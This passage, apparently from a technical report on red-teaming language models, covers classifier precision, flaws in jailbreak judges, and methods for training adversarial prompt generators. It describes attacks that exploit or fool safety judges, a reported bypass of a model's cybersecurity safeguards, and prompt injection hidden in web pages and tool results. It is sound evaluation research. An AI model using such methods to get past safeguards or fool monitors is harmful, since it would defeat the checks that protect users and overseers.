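Precision fell on the pharmacy's live traffic because harmful answers were rare. Rarity also lowers the precision of good classifiers on a large service. The table uses an example of one million outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a classifier with 93% recall. The last column shows a balanced test set of 2,000 outputs.

| | 1% false positive rate | 0.1% false positive rate | Balanced test, 1% false positive rate |
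|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs flagged | 930 of 1,000 | 930 of 1,000 | 930 of 1,000 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 9,990 of 999,000 | 999 of 999,000 | 10 of 1,000 |
| Precision | 8.5% | 48% | 99% |

In use, more than nine flags in ten would be false, though a developer who saw only the balanced test would expect one in a hundred. Even at a false positive rate of 0.1%, about half would be false. The second column is also optimistic for a team that reaches that rate only by raising the threshold on the same classifier, because recall would fall too. At 70% recall, precision would be 41%.

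*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed system in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 receives a short instruction after each response to assess the conversation for misuse. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. At a 1% false positive rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, about 7% of the flags would be correct, which would be too few for automatic blocking but can be enough for choosing which conversations to review.

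A second classifier can improve precision a great deal. In the million-output example, the 1% setting passes on 10,920 outputs. If a second classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, about 884 harmful and 100 harmless outputs remain, and precision is 90%. Real gains will be smaller, because the harmless outputs that the first classifier wrongly flagged are likely to be hard for the second to classify too. Combining classifiers that make different mistakes helps. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less closely related to a separate classifier's scores than the scores of two separate classifiers were to each other.

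### Four uses, four settings

| Use | Cost of a false flag | Cost of a miss | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | The model loses a harmless document | The model may learn from a harmful one | Low threshold |
| Blocking outputs | A user loses a legitimate answer | Harm may reach the user or others | The lowest threshold that meets the false positive limit |
| Scoring attacks | ASR is too high | ASR is too low | Fixed in advance, with both error rates measured |
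| Rewarding a generator | The generator learns to produce false alarms | The generator abandons a real attack | Raw score, no threshold |

When filtering training data, a developer can usually accept losing some harmless documents, but the losses won't be even across subjects. A filter for weapons chemistry might remove 1% of all harmless text but most of the harmless text on toxicology, so the developer should check losses by subject before deleting anything.

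For scoring attacks, the earlier formula for a judge's errors can be turned round to estimate the true success rate:

α = (measured ASR − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate).

If each goal gets one try and a judge with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30 measures an attack success rate of 0.60, the corrected rate is 0.50. This correction works only if the team measured both the recall and the false positive rate on outputs like those it is scoring, and attacks can change outputs enough to raise a judge's error rate. The team also shouldn't adjust the threshold after seeing the results.

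If a generator's reward is a yes-or-no verdict, nearly all the early prompts may fail and earn the same reward. The low-variance reward models that Razin and colleagues studied have the same drawback. A raw score can still favour the prompts that came closest to succeeding. The final count of successes should come from human labels or a different judge, as the GPT-3 experiment showed.

### Look-alikes, over-blocking and retraining

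The harmless examples in the training data have to share the vocabulary of the harmful requests, or a classifier for weapons questions can score well by reacting to any mention of chemistry. Sharma and colleagues consider the list of permitted content essential for limiting false refusals, and they expanded it substantially after the prototype. Even so, false positives were more noticeable on chemistry questions than in general traffic. Such a difference can be hard to see in the overall false positive rate. If chemistry makes up 1% of traffic and the classifier wrongly blocks a tenth of it, the overall rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points.

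Developers sometimes block harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, a band of probably harmless requests that they block in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic made this margin wider than for earlier models, and it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. False positives did less harm because blocked questions went to a less capable model, which still answered them.

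*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. The number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests, but it published no miss rate. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from the classifier being more accurate and how much from it being more permissive.

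New attacks can require retraining a classifier to block more. After Fable 5's release, Anthropic learned of a way past its cybersecurity safeguards and trained a new classifier to block it. The technique had produced only routine defensive work, of a kind the safeguards blocked as a precaution. Training a classifier to block such borderline cases may well make it block more legitimate work too.

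A team that retrains after a new failure should therefore add both the new attack and harmless look-alikes to the training data, and hold back some variants of each for testing. It also has to reset the threshold, because a score of 0.8 from the new classifier may not mean the same thing as before. Rerunning the old test sets will show whether retraining has weakened the classifier against earlier attacks.

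## Checking the classifier on attacked outputs

A threshold set on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how well a classifier will judge attacked outputs, because attacks change the text it has to classify. High agreement with human labels on a standard test set doesn't establish this either, even when the set contains jailbreaks, because agreement depends heavily on which attacks and models produced the outputs and how many of them were easy to classify.

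### The original validation results

Much jailbreak research relies on two judges from 2024. For one of them, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, fine-tuned Llama 2 13B to decide whether an output carries out a specific harmful request. A clear attempt counts, even if the code in it wouldn't run. On about 600 attacked outputs, the judge matched the majority of human labellers 93.2% of the time, compared with 88.4% for a GPT-4 judge and 69.9% for a keyword test. It was also right at least 93% of the time on each of three other sets, which contained refusals that turned into harmful answers, harmless paragraphs, and harmful answers to some other request. Llama Guard was right on only 51% of the first set.

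*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) tested the StrongREJECT scoring method on 1,361 responses to 17 jailbreaks. Five people rated how useful each response would be to an attacker, and the median was the reference score. On a scale from 0 to 1, StrongREJECT scored responses 0.012 too high on average, and keyword matching 0.484 too high. StrongREJECT also ranked the jailbreaks in nearly the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.85), while keyword matching tended to reverse the order (−0.39). StrongREJECT's average error was 0.08 over all responses, but 0.20 on the more difficult ones, which people had scored above zero.

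These were good results, and both test sets contained attacked outputs. But Mazeika and colleagues chose their 600 outputs so that their classifier flagged half of them, which makes harmful outputs far more common than in most red-team runs. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran the released classifier on 596 of these outputs and found a recall of 97% and a precision of 84%, which imply a false positive rate of about 16%. If only 5% of outputs were harmful, a classifier with the same error rates would have a precision of about 24%.

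Gao also prompted three small general models to act as judges. They had the opposite fault, with a precision of 81% to 94% but a recall of only 6% to 65%. Gao hadn't tuned their instructions, so better wording might help.

### What attacks change

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that attack prompts containing strings of nonsense can make a model ramble, and that judges sometimes mistake the rambling for compliance. In one earlier study, the judge flagged outputs that contained only a special marker for unknown text or for the end of a message. Other attacks leave the text fluent but spread the harm over several answers. Jeon and colleagues' seven judges had a kappa of 0.23 overall, but only 0.095 on attacks that split a request into harmless-looking parts.

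Models also write differently from one another, so a judge validated on one model's refusals may misclassify another's. Small models often produce muddled half-answers that are hard for anyone to classify. Difficulty also depends on the kind of harm, since an explicit threat is easier to recognise than subtle propaganda or a plausible error in a chemical procedure. A validation set usually covers a few combinations of attack, model and harm, and a red team will soon produce others.

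### The "Coin Flip" audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, March 2026) tests how well judges work under these distribution shifts. It uses 100 HarmBench requests to attack four open-weight models (Gemma 3 1B and 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B). The five attack methods differ in how much they depend on a judge. Direct prompting repeats the plain request, GCG searches for a suffix using the target model's gradients, and PAIR has another model rewrite the prompt. GCG-REINFORCE adds a judge's score to the search objective. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts and keeps the output that a judge scores as most harmful.

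People rated the outputs from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. As in HarmBench, an answer could count as harmful even if it contained mistakes. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and paid a labelling company to label another 4,272, for a total of 6,642. They rechecked 90 of the company's labels and agreed on whether the output was harmful in 95% of cases.

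They then checked four judges against the human labels: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. The test used 2,746 outputs, balanced so that half of those from each model and attack were harmful, which means guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the main text and 53% according to a figure caption. The HarmBench classifier had matched human labels 93% of the time in its original validation. In this test, it was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs under direct prompting and 58% of Gemma 3 27B's.

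A different threshold would not have helped much. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a judge scores a random harmful output above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's values ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. When a judge ranks outputs almost at random, any threshold will miss many harmful ones or flag many harmless ones.

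Combining the judges didn't solve the problem either. Their average scores had no clear relation to the human ratings. Schwinn and colleagues also measured how far the judges agreed on each output, using

concordance = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

where p is the share of judges that call the output harmful. Concordance is 1 when all four agree and 0 when they split two against two. For some requests the judges were almost unanimous and still usually wrong. Newer models may share errors in the same way. *Into the Gray Zone* (2026) reports a small check on 20 outputs in which several recent models agreed closely with each other, yet all of them gave a higher attack success rate (ASR) than people did. GPT-5's figure was 25 percentage points too high.

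The audit swaps the percentages of harmful and harmless outputs. It gives 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 of 6,642 is about 22%. Its description of the ratings also supports the lower figure, because the number of outputs falls with each step from 1 to 5 and the top three ratings therefore can't hold more than 60% of the total. The text also gives the number of labels once as 6,442, but the two batches add up to 6,642.

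### A sample of hard cases

The 22% also measures the precision of the small fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT. The researchers first ran this classifier on every attack output, then had people label only the outputs it scored above 0.5. Nearly four in five of its flags were false. The researchers left out the rest because most attempts end in an obvious refusal, and labelling thousands of refusals would have used up the budget.

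Because of this selection, the near-chance result doesn't describe the four judges' accuracy on all attacked outputs. Suppose a red team has 1,000 outputs, 50 of them harmful. StrongREJECT flags 40 of the harmful ones and 142 of the harmless ones, a precision of 22%. A second judge is right on only half of these 182 flagged outputs. It labels the other 818 harmless and is right about 808 of them. Its overall accuracy is 899 out of 1,000, or 90%. A judge can therefore have excellent agreement on a mixed test set and still do no better than chance on the outputs that determine the attack success rate.

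The audit can't show how much harm the judges miss, because nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT passed as harmless. A judge with many false flags and many misses might still report roughly the right ASR. The four judges are also older and apply different definitions. Llama Guard flags content in its own list of categories, while the labellers checked for compliance with a request, so some of the disagreement is probably about what counts as harm.

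Other studies suggest that judges can do better on difficult outputs. Mu tested six judging methods on the 330 responses from GPT-4o mini that included no refusals. StrongREJECT was right on 93% of them when a recent model applied its instructions, while labelling every attack a failure would have been right on 78%. But all the responses came from one fairly capable model, and the audit found the outputs of smaller models somewhat harder to judge.

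Three other studies published both false positive and false negative rates. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) checked a GPT-4 judge on 100 outputs, and *ATTCK-R* (2026), which describes an automated multi-turn attack, used 300 conversations. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), staff labelled 600 attempts and compared their labels with the combined verdicts of three automated judges.

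| Check | Outputs | Harmless outputs flagged | Harmful outputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, rerun by Gao | 596 | 16% | 3% |
| GPT-4 judge, *Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness* | 100 | 4.8% | 13.2% |
| Judge in *ATTCK-R* | 300 | 12% | 15% |
| Three judges, *AI Security Leaderboard* | 600 | 2.3% | 23.6% |

In the last case, missed harm is the larger problem. If half of all attacks truly succeeded, the ASR measured by the three judges would be about 39%. The share of successful attacks they missed ranged from 11% in cybersecurity to 33% in biology, so a model that is vulnerable to biology attacks would look safer than it is. The 4.8% from the smallest check appears to be three false flags among 62 harmless outputs, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 13%.

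### Two datasets from the audit

Schwinn and colleagues released two datasets to help with these problems. One of them, ReliableBench, keeps only the 41 of the 100 requests on which judges did best, which raises the judges' average accuracy to 70%. They chose these requests using the same labels they used to measure the improvement, so the gain may be smaller on new outputs. Even 70% is low for balanced data. Dropping the requests that are hard to judge also removes the harms that are hard to recognise, which a red team may care about most.

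JudgeStressTest contains 971 outputs that at least three of the four judges misclassified. To check that these are hard for judges in general, the researchers picked difficult outputs using three judges and tested the fourth on them. Accuracies that had been between 50% and 60% fell sharply, to 17% in one case. The dataset can show whether a new judge makes the same mistakes as earlier ones. Because every item was chosen for having fooled judges, a score on it doesn't estimate accuracy in a real run.

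### False flags from sampling and optimisation

An attack that samples many outputs gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If its errors are independent, a judge with a false positive rate of just 0.1% has a 63% chance of at least one false flag in 1,000 harmless outputs, and a chance of over 99.9% in 10,000. With 10,000 outputs per goal, a model that never produced anything harmful would have an ASR per goal of nearly 100%.

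The audit found this pattern with Best-of-N. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR of the methods tested, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision for that method. This correction probably lowers Best-of-N's ASR too much, because it treats each goal as if it had only one flagged output. Best-of-N can produce many flagged outputs for one goal, and the goal counts as a success if any of them is actually harmful. The corrected ranking is therefore less certain than the finding that the original figures were inflated.

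Optimisation can exploit a judge more directly, because a search that rewards a high score will find outputs that the judge overrates. The generators rewarded by the CREAK classifiers are an early example. The StrongREJECT paper warns that an attacker could optimise against its score, and Souly and colleagues had not tested how reliable the score would remain. In the audit, human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as the searches went on. This is consistent with the attacks mainly exploiting the judge, but the evidence is weakened because people rated only flagged outputs. A search could have produced more and more real successes without changing the average rating of those outputs.

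The standard precaution is to use one judge during the search and another for the final score. Mazeika and colleagues released a second classifier for use during the search, built on a different base model with half of the training data, and forbade direct optimisation against the first. They report that the two classifiers made 51 and 41 errors on the validation set, with 26 in common, and consider the classifiers distinct enough. But if the errors were independent, the classifiers would share only three or four. A search that fools the second classifier therefore has a good chance of fooling the first, so the precaution helps but can't replace human labels.

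*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) uses a fast scorer to steer the attack, then has five models from five companies judge every apparent success. An output counts as a success only if at least four label it harmful. An earlier panel in the same project had three judges, one of which confirmed 99% to 100% of cases and so added almost nothing to the vote. A team can detect such a judge by comparing the judges' confirmation rates. Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes, as the audit's unanimous errors suggest, and requiring four votes out of five will also discard some real successes.

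### Correcting a reported rate

The simplest correction multiplies the reported ASR by the judge's precision. With the audit's overall precision of 22%, a reported ASR of 60% becomes 0.60 × 0.22, or about 13%. This is valid if each reported success is based on one flagged output, the judge has no false negatives, and the precision was measured on the same attack and model.

If each flag has a 22% chance of being real, the chance that at least one of five independent flags is real is 1 − 0.78⁵, or about 71%. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each goal instead of stopping at the first. However, the flags are unlikely to be independent. If the model gives the same style of answer five times and the judge misreads that style, all five flags will be wrong. When the flags are always right or wrong together like this, the chance stays at 22%. For most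 goals the true figure will be between 22% and 71%, and having a person read the five outputs is quicker than estimating it.

To allow for missed harm as well, the team can use the earlier formula that includes both recall and the false positive rate. If a judge flags 12% of outputs, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, the estimate is

(0.12 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.093,

or about 9.3%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to put an interval around such an estimate. Apart from small adjustments for small samples, the variance is

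[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − α)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + α² r(1 − r)/m₁] ÷ (r − f)²,

where p is the share flagged among n outputs, α is the corrected rate, f is the false positive rate measured on m₀ harmless outputs, and r is the recall measured on m₁ harmful ones. With 2,000 outputs, 200 harmless labels and 100 harmful ones, the 95% interval is 9.3% plus or minus 4.2 percentage points. About three quarters of the variance comes from the false positive rate. Increasing the harmless labels to 1,000 would reduce the margin to 2.7 points, so when attacks rarely succeed, extra labels on harmless outputs are the most useful ones to buy.

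The correction is unreliable when the judge is weak. It divides by r − f, a quantity Fiedler (2026) examines in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The audit's average accuracy of 57% on balanced data corresponds to an r − f of 0.14, and dividing by 0.14 multiplies any error in the false positive rate by about seven. A team with a judge this weak needs a better one or human labels, because no formula can recover the missing information.

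Using a classifier's error rates on one model's outputs to correct the results for another model is also risky. In one of Fiedler's tests, judges graded two models' answers to biology exam questions. For one judge, r − f was 0.09 on the first model and 0.38 on the second. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. The judges graded correctness rather than harm, but the arithmetic is the same for an ASR.

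Published error margins can fail to account for this kind of bias. *ATTCK-R* reports a false positive rate of about 12% and a miss rate of about 15%, and puts the resulting error in ASR at roughly 2.5 percentage points. The formula for a judge's errors gives an error that small only if the real ASR is between about 35% and 54%, where false positives and misses nearly cancel out. At a real ASR of 10%, the measured ASR would be about 19%.

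### Auditing a judge by hand

A team can avoid most of these assumptions by labelling random samples of both flagged and unflagged outputs for each attack on each model. Suppose one attack on one model produces 2,000 outputs, and the judge flags 240.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 240 | 1,760 |
| Random sample labelled by people | 100 | 200 |
| Harmful in the sample | 62 | 4 |
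| Estimated contribution to the success rate | 12% × 62% = 7.4% | 88% × 2% = 1.8% |

The estimated success rate per attempt is 9.2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 12%. This takes 300 labels, as in the previous example, but the interval is narrower because each sample is weighted by the known number of outputs it represents. The labels also give an estimate of the judge's recall, which the "Coin Flip" audit lacks. The judge flagged an estimated 149 harmful outputs and missed about 35, a recall of around 81%. This estimate is much less certain than the success rate because it depends on only four missed outputs in the labelled sample. Repeating this for each combination of four models and five attacks would take 6,000 labels, slightly fewer than Schwinn and colleagues collected.

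The labellers shouldn't know the judge's verdict, which attack produced an output or which model wrote it. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) give a good example in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They tested whether models that share a training run fail on the same prompts, and worried that a judge would repeat its mistakes on similar responses and exaggerate the similarity. Two of them each labelled 1,200 responses without seeing the judge's verdict, the model's name or the other's labels. Their kappa was 0.65, and they settled disagreements by discussion before comparing their labels with the judge's. The effect remained under the human labels but was smaller, at 0.156 (interval 0.036 to 0.294) compared with 0.203 under the judge's.

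An interval also has to allow for repeated attempts at the same goal. Fifty outputs for one goal resemble each other and carry less information than fifty outputs for different goals. To account for this, the team can draw goals at random from the data, with replacement, keeping all the outputs for each goal together. It then recalculates the result and repeats the process a thousand times or more. The interval is the middle 95% of the results.

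To measure ASR per goal, labellers should read the flagged outputs for each goal until they confirm a success or run out. The judge's rare mistakes then aren't counted as successes, however many outputs are sampled. With 100 goals and at most five flagged outputs for each, this takes no more than 500 labels. If labellers read only five of several hundred flagged outputs for a goal, they may miss a real success, so the team should report the limit. Labellers should also read a sample of unflagged outputs from goals that appear to have failed.

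The team should fix the remaining settings before the run, including the judge's version and threshold and the maximum output length. Mazeika and colleagues found that output length alone could change a keyword-based ASR by up to 30%. The audit should use outputs produced after the search, because by then the attack may have exploited the judge. A new attack method or target model needs a new sample, because the old error rates may no longer apply.

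## Training a model to write adversarial prompts

Once a red team can trust its judge, it can use the judge to train a generator. The generator can write new attacks to replace stored ones that a developer has blocked, and the team can steer it towards parts of the harm policy that the stored attacks don't cover. Most of the cost comes at the start, so the cost per attack falls with use. In a hypothetical case where training costs $5,000 and each attack then costs 5 cents, 1,000 attacks cost about $5 each and 100,000 cost 10 cents each. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which describes an automated red team for agents, reports an average generation cost of at most 10 cents per successful attack.

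These advantages depend on the attacks differing from one another, and training for success tends to make them alike.

### Four methods from 2022

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model to attack a chatbot built on the same model. A smaller classifier, trained on conversations in which paid workers had tried to provoke chatbots, scored how offensive each reply was.

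"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" compares four ways of producing questions. In zero-shot generation, the model wrote half a million questions from a one-line instruction with no examples. Few-shot generation added five of those questions to the instruction as examples, favouring ones that had drawn offensive replies. In supervised learning, the model was trained further on the zero-shot questions that had drawn such replies. Reinforcement learning started from the supervised model and rewarded questions according to how offensive a classifier rated the replies, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

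| Method | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42 | 71% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44 | 67% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 50 | 62% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.4 | 13.9% | 52 | 61% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 79 | 33% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.3 | 42.3% | 84 | 23% |
| Questions by paid people | 11.7% | 49 | 69% |

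Self-BLEU measures how much wording each question shares with the others, so a higher score means less variety. With the weakest penalty, the generator got offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but it suffered mode collapse, with 78% of its questions containing the same word. Zero-shot questions rarely drew offensive replies, but half a million of them produced 18,444 varied failures.

As in the GPT-3 experiment, the percentages come from the classifier that supplied the reward. Other results don't depend on that classifier. Perez and colleagues used text matching to find 1,709 replies that repeated 13 consecutive words from the training data. They then changed the instruction to ask for questions about phone numbers, and 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained a phone number. The chatbot gave out a suicide helpline in the wrong context, a hospital's number as its own and some real mobile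 numbers. They created another test by replacing "phone number" with "email address" in the instruction, which shows how little work it takes to steer a generator.

The generated questions also exposed faults that people had missed. Of the 100 phrases most associated with offensive replies, 37 never appeared in the human dataset. About 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 20% of the generated ones, so the two sets of questions partly tested different things.

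*No Offense Taken* (2023) used the same methods with much smaller models and found that the results of reinforcement learning depended heavily on the starting model. Reinforcement learning raised the share of offensive replies from 42% to 69% when it began from a model trained on few-shot questions, but the share stayed at 4% when it began from one trained on zero-shot questions. Reinforcement learning strengthens successes that the generator already produces occasionally, so it has little to strengthen if there are hardly any.

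### The general objective

Most later methods change some part of the same objective. The generator learns to maximise the average of

R(y) + λ D(x) − β log[π(x) ÷ π₀(x)],

where x is a prompt from the generator and y is the target model's output. The classifier's score R and the weighted diversity term λD play the same part as in the GPT-3 experiment. In the last term, π(x) is the probability that the generator writes the prompt, and π₀(x) is the probability that the starting language model would have written it. The average of this logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the generator has drifted. The weight β sets how much drift counts.

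Without the score, training does not favour prompts that succeed, and the generator's results resemble zero-shot generation. The drift penalty is needed because the generator can otherwise move from ordinary language to nonsense strings that happen to score highly. Even with the penalty, developers often need extra rules. Perez and colleagues, for example, gave a fixed negative reward to any output without a question mark.

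What happens without the diversity term can be worked out exactly. If λ is zero, the best possible generator writes each prompt with a probability proportional to

π₀(x) × exp(R ÷ β),

where R is now the prompt's average score. Take two prompts that the starting model was equally likely to write, one scoring 1.0 and the other 0.8. With β at 0.5, the generator will write the better one about 1.5 times as often. With β at 0.02, it will do so about 22,000 times as often, and the weaker prompt effectively disappears although it works nearly as well. A large β keeps more prompts in use but holds the generator close to a model that rarely succeeds. Adjusting the penalty therefore only trades variety for success, as the 2022 figures show.

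Newer models also lose diversity. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker with a reward only for success and measured the spread of its attacks on each goal relative to the untrained attacker's. In three runs, the spread fell to between 0.61 and 0.63 of its original value while the attack success rate kept rising, so a team tracking only the success rate would have missed the decline.

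*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) examines why a generator's attacks become less varied during training. Attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than attacks that resembled earlier failures, so the reward kept steering the generator towards attacks like those that had already worked. Retraining the target model alongside the generator delayed this narrowing but did not prevent it. Halfway through training, the spread of attacks was 0.89 with a retrained target and 0.50 with a fixed one.

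### Rewards for novelty

The most direct remedy is to reward the generator for writing something new. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) compare each prompt with everything the generator has written so far in training. They penalise shared wording and similar embeddings, so a successful prompt receives less reward each time the generator repeats it. A diversity term that compares prompts only within one batch, like the one in the GPT-3 experiment, is weaker because the generator can satisfy it by producing the same varied set in every batch.

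In tests on small models, this method drew out at least about as many toxic replies as ordinary reinforcement learning, with much more varied prompts. Of the simpler changes tested, sampling the generator's words more randomly increased variety by a smaller amount, and a heavier drift penalty made the prompts less successful.

Hong and colleagues also used an attacker with only 137 million parameters against Llama 2 7B Chat, a model trained to avoid toxic output. They report 196 prompts that drew toxic replies, but few people would call the replies in the four main-text examples toxic, though they are confused and perhaps rude. In one, which the classifier rated 94% likely to be toxic, the model mistakes the user for a language model and politely says that they therefore can't become a doctor. A reward for novelty can add to such classifier errors, since it encourages the generator to look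 for new ones as well as new faults in the target model.

The extra reward is also hard to tune. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards based on the history of prompts encourage diversity at first but lose their effect as training continues. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a diversity term improved some training runs. But when the researchers added it to their best configuration, training collapsed and the attacks almost stopped working, for reasons they couldn't explain.

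Another group of methods changes the goal of training. Lee et al. use a GFlowNet, a training method that aims to make the probability of each prompt proportional to its reward. In the simplest version, a perfectly trained generator would produce a prompt with a reward of 0.8 twice as often as one with a reward of 0.4, so neither would disappear. They found the balance between high- and low-reward prompts hard to set in practice, so they used the GFlowNet only to collect good prompts and then trained a fresh copy of the starting model on them.

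Part of the difficulty is that the exact probability of a prompt is R(x) ÷ Z, where Z is the total reward of every possible prompt. Nobody can add that up, so training has to estimate it. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, avoid Z by comparing prompts in pairs, because

π(x₁) ÷ π(x₂) = R(x₁) ÷ R(x₂)

whatever the value of Z. They also mask unreliable rewards and add a term for fluency, because the generator could otherwise get stuck on gibberish. *DiveR-CT* raises an objection that better arithmetic doesn't answer. A generator can give a type of attack its proper share only after finding an example of it, and matching probabilities gives it no particular reason to search.

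### An archive with one place for each kind of attack

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) builds variety into the search instead of into a reward, and does not train an attacker. It uses a grid of ten categories of harm by ten styles of attack, with one prompt in each of the 100 cells. At every step, a language model takes a prompt from the grid and rewrites it to fit another cell, usually one whose current prompt works badly. The target model answers the new prompt, and a judge compares that answer with the one the cell's current prompt produced. Whichever prompt produced the more harmful answer stays in the cell.

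A prompt can fill only one cell, however well it works, but it can be used to create prompts for the others. After 2,000 steps, 92% of the prompts in the grid succeeded against Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B, and 98% against two weaker models. These rates cover only the 100 prompts that remained after selection, so they aren't comparable with the rates in the 2022 experiment, which cover all the questions generated.

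A full grid can still contain near-copies, because one prompt may fit several categories with small changes. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore discard rewrites that are too similar to the original. Removing this filter raised the grid's ASR from 92% to 99%, but it also raised Self-BLEU from 0.42 to 0.79 (here on a scale from 0 to 1). Choosing between the two versions by ASR alone would therefore favour the one with more near-copies.

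The prompts in each finished grid were also tested on other models, with four responses per prompt. On average, the attack success rate was half that on the original target, but it varied widely between pairs of models. Prompts developed on Mistral 7B worked 1% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat, while prompts developed on Vicuna 7B worked 93% of the time on Mistral. Prompts developed on the more resistant Llama models generally transferred better, so a team that can run only one search should probably run it on its most resistant target.

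The measured success rate again depends heavily on the judge. On 1,000 prompts written for 100 specified harmful behaviours, Llama Guard counted 66 successes and the benchmark's classifier counted eight. In a separate test on cyberattacks, an automatic evaluation gave an attack success rate of 100% for all four target models, while human experts put it at 80% to 94%.

A grid covers only the combinations that somebody thought to include. *RainbowPlus* (2025) stores several prompts in each cell, which adds examples but no new categories. It collected 10,418 unique prompts against one model, where the original method would have kept 100. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) trains generators and then measures them with this kind of grid, sorting their prompts into cells and recording the best in each.

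### Choosing goals separately from writing attacks

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) point out that choosing a harmful output to aim for and finding a way to get it need different tools. An ordinary language model can list thousands of varied goals or extract them from an old red-team dataset, and the goals needn't work as attacks themselves. For each goal, the model also writes a question for the judge, such as whether the answer explains a particular crime in detail. Reinforcement learning is then used to find attacks for these already varied goals.

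The generator makes several attempts at each goal and earns more if a new attempt differs from the earlier ones. Two attempts at one goal will always share some content, so Beutel and colleagues try to compare only the style. If φ is the embedding of an attack, they use

φ(style) = φ − Pφ,

where P picks out the part of the embedding that lies in the directions of the goals. They also found that the generator could raise its diversity score by adding meaningless text, so they penalise long prompts.

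The reward is the product of its parts rather than their sum, so the generator can't give up on one aim and make up for it on another. For example, a prompt that scores 1 for success and 0 for novelty gets a reward of 0, while one that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.25. Adding the scores would give both prompts a reward of 1.

The team trained attacker models about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, with three runs for each method. In the table, diversity runs from low to high, and success is determined by OpenAI's moderation classifier.

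| Method | Success per attempt | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Several attempts, rewarded for style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

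The new methods succeeded somewhat less often, but their attacks were several times as diverse. The curiosity method did worse on both success and diversity, but its success rate varied so much between runs (a spread of 42 percentage points) that three runs are too few to settle the comparison. Beutel and colleagues also read the attacks and found those from the curiosity method fairly uniform, regardless of what the scores suggested.

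When a further check counted only answers that achieved the assigned goal, success fell to 15% for the version with one attempt and 3% for those with several. The moderation classifier had supplied half of the success reward, and the generator had largely learned to satisfy it and ignore the goal. For prompt injection, the question written for each goal was the only measure of success, so this shortcut didn't exist. The trained attackers succeeded on 32% to 42% of attempts, compared with 2% without training. They had trained on instructions hidden in web pages, while the test used new goals and hid the instructions in the results of function calls. Separating the goals from the attacks seems to work best when the reward depends on the goal alone.

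### A loop between dataset and generator

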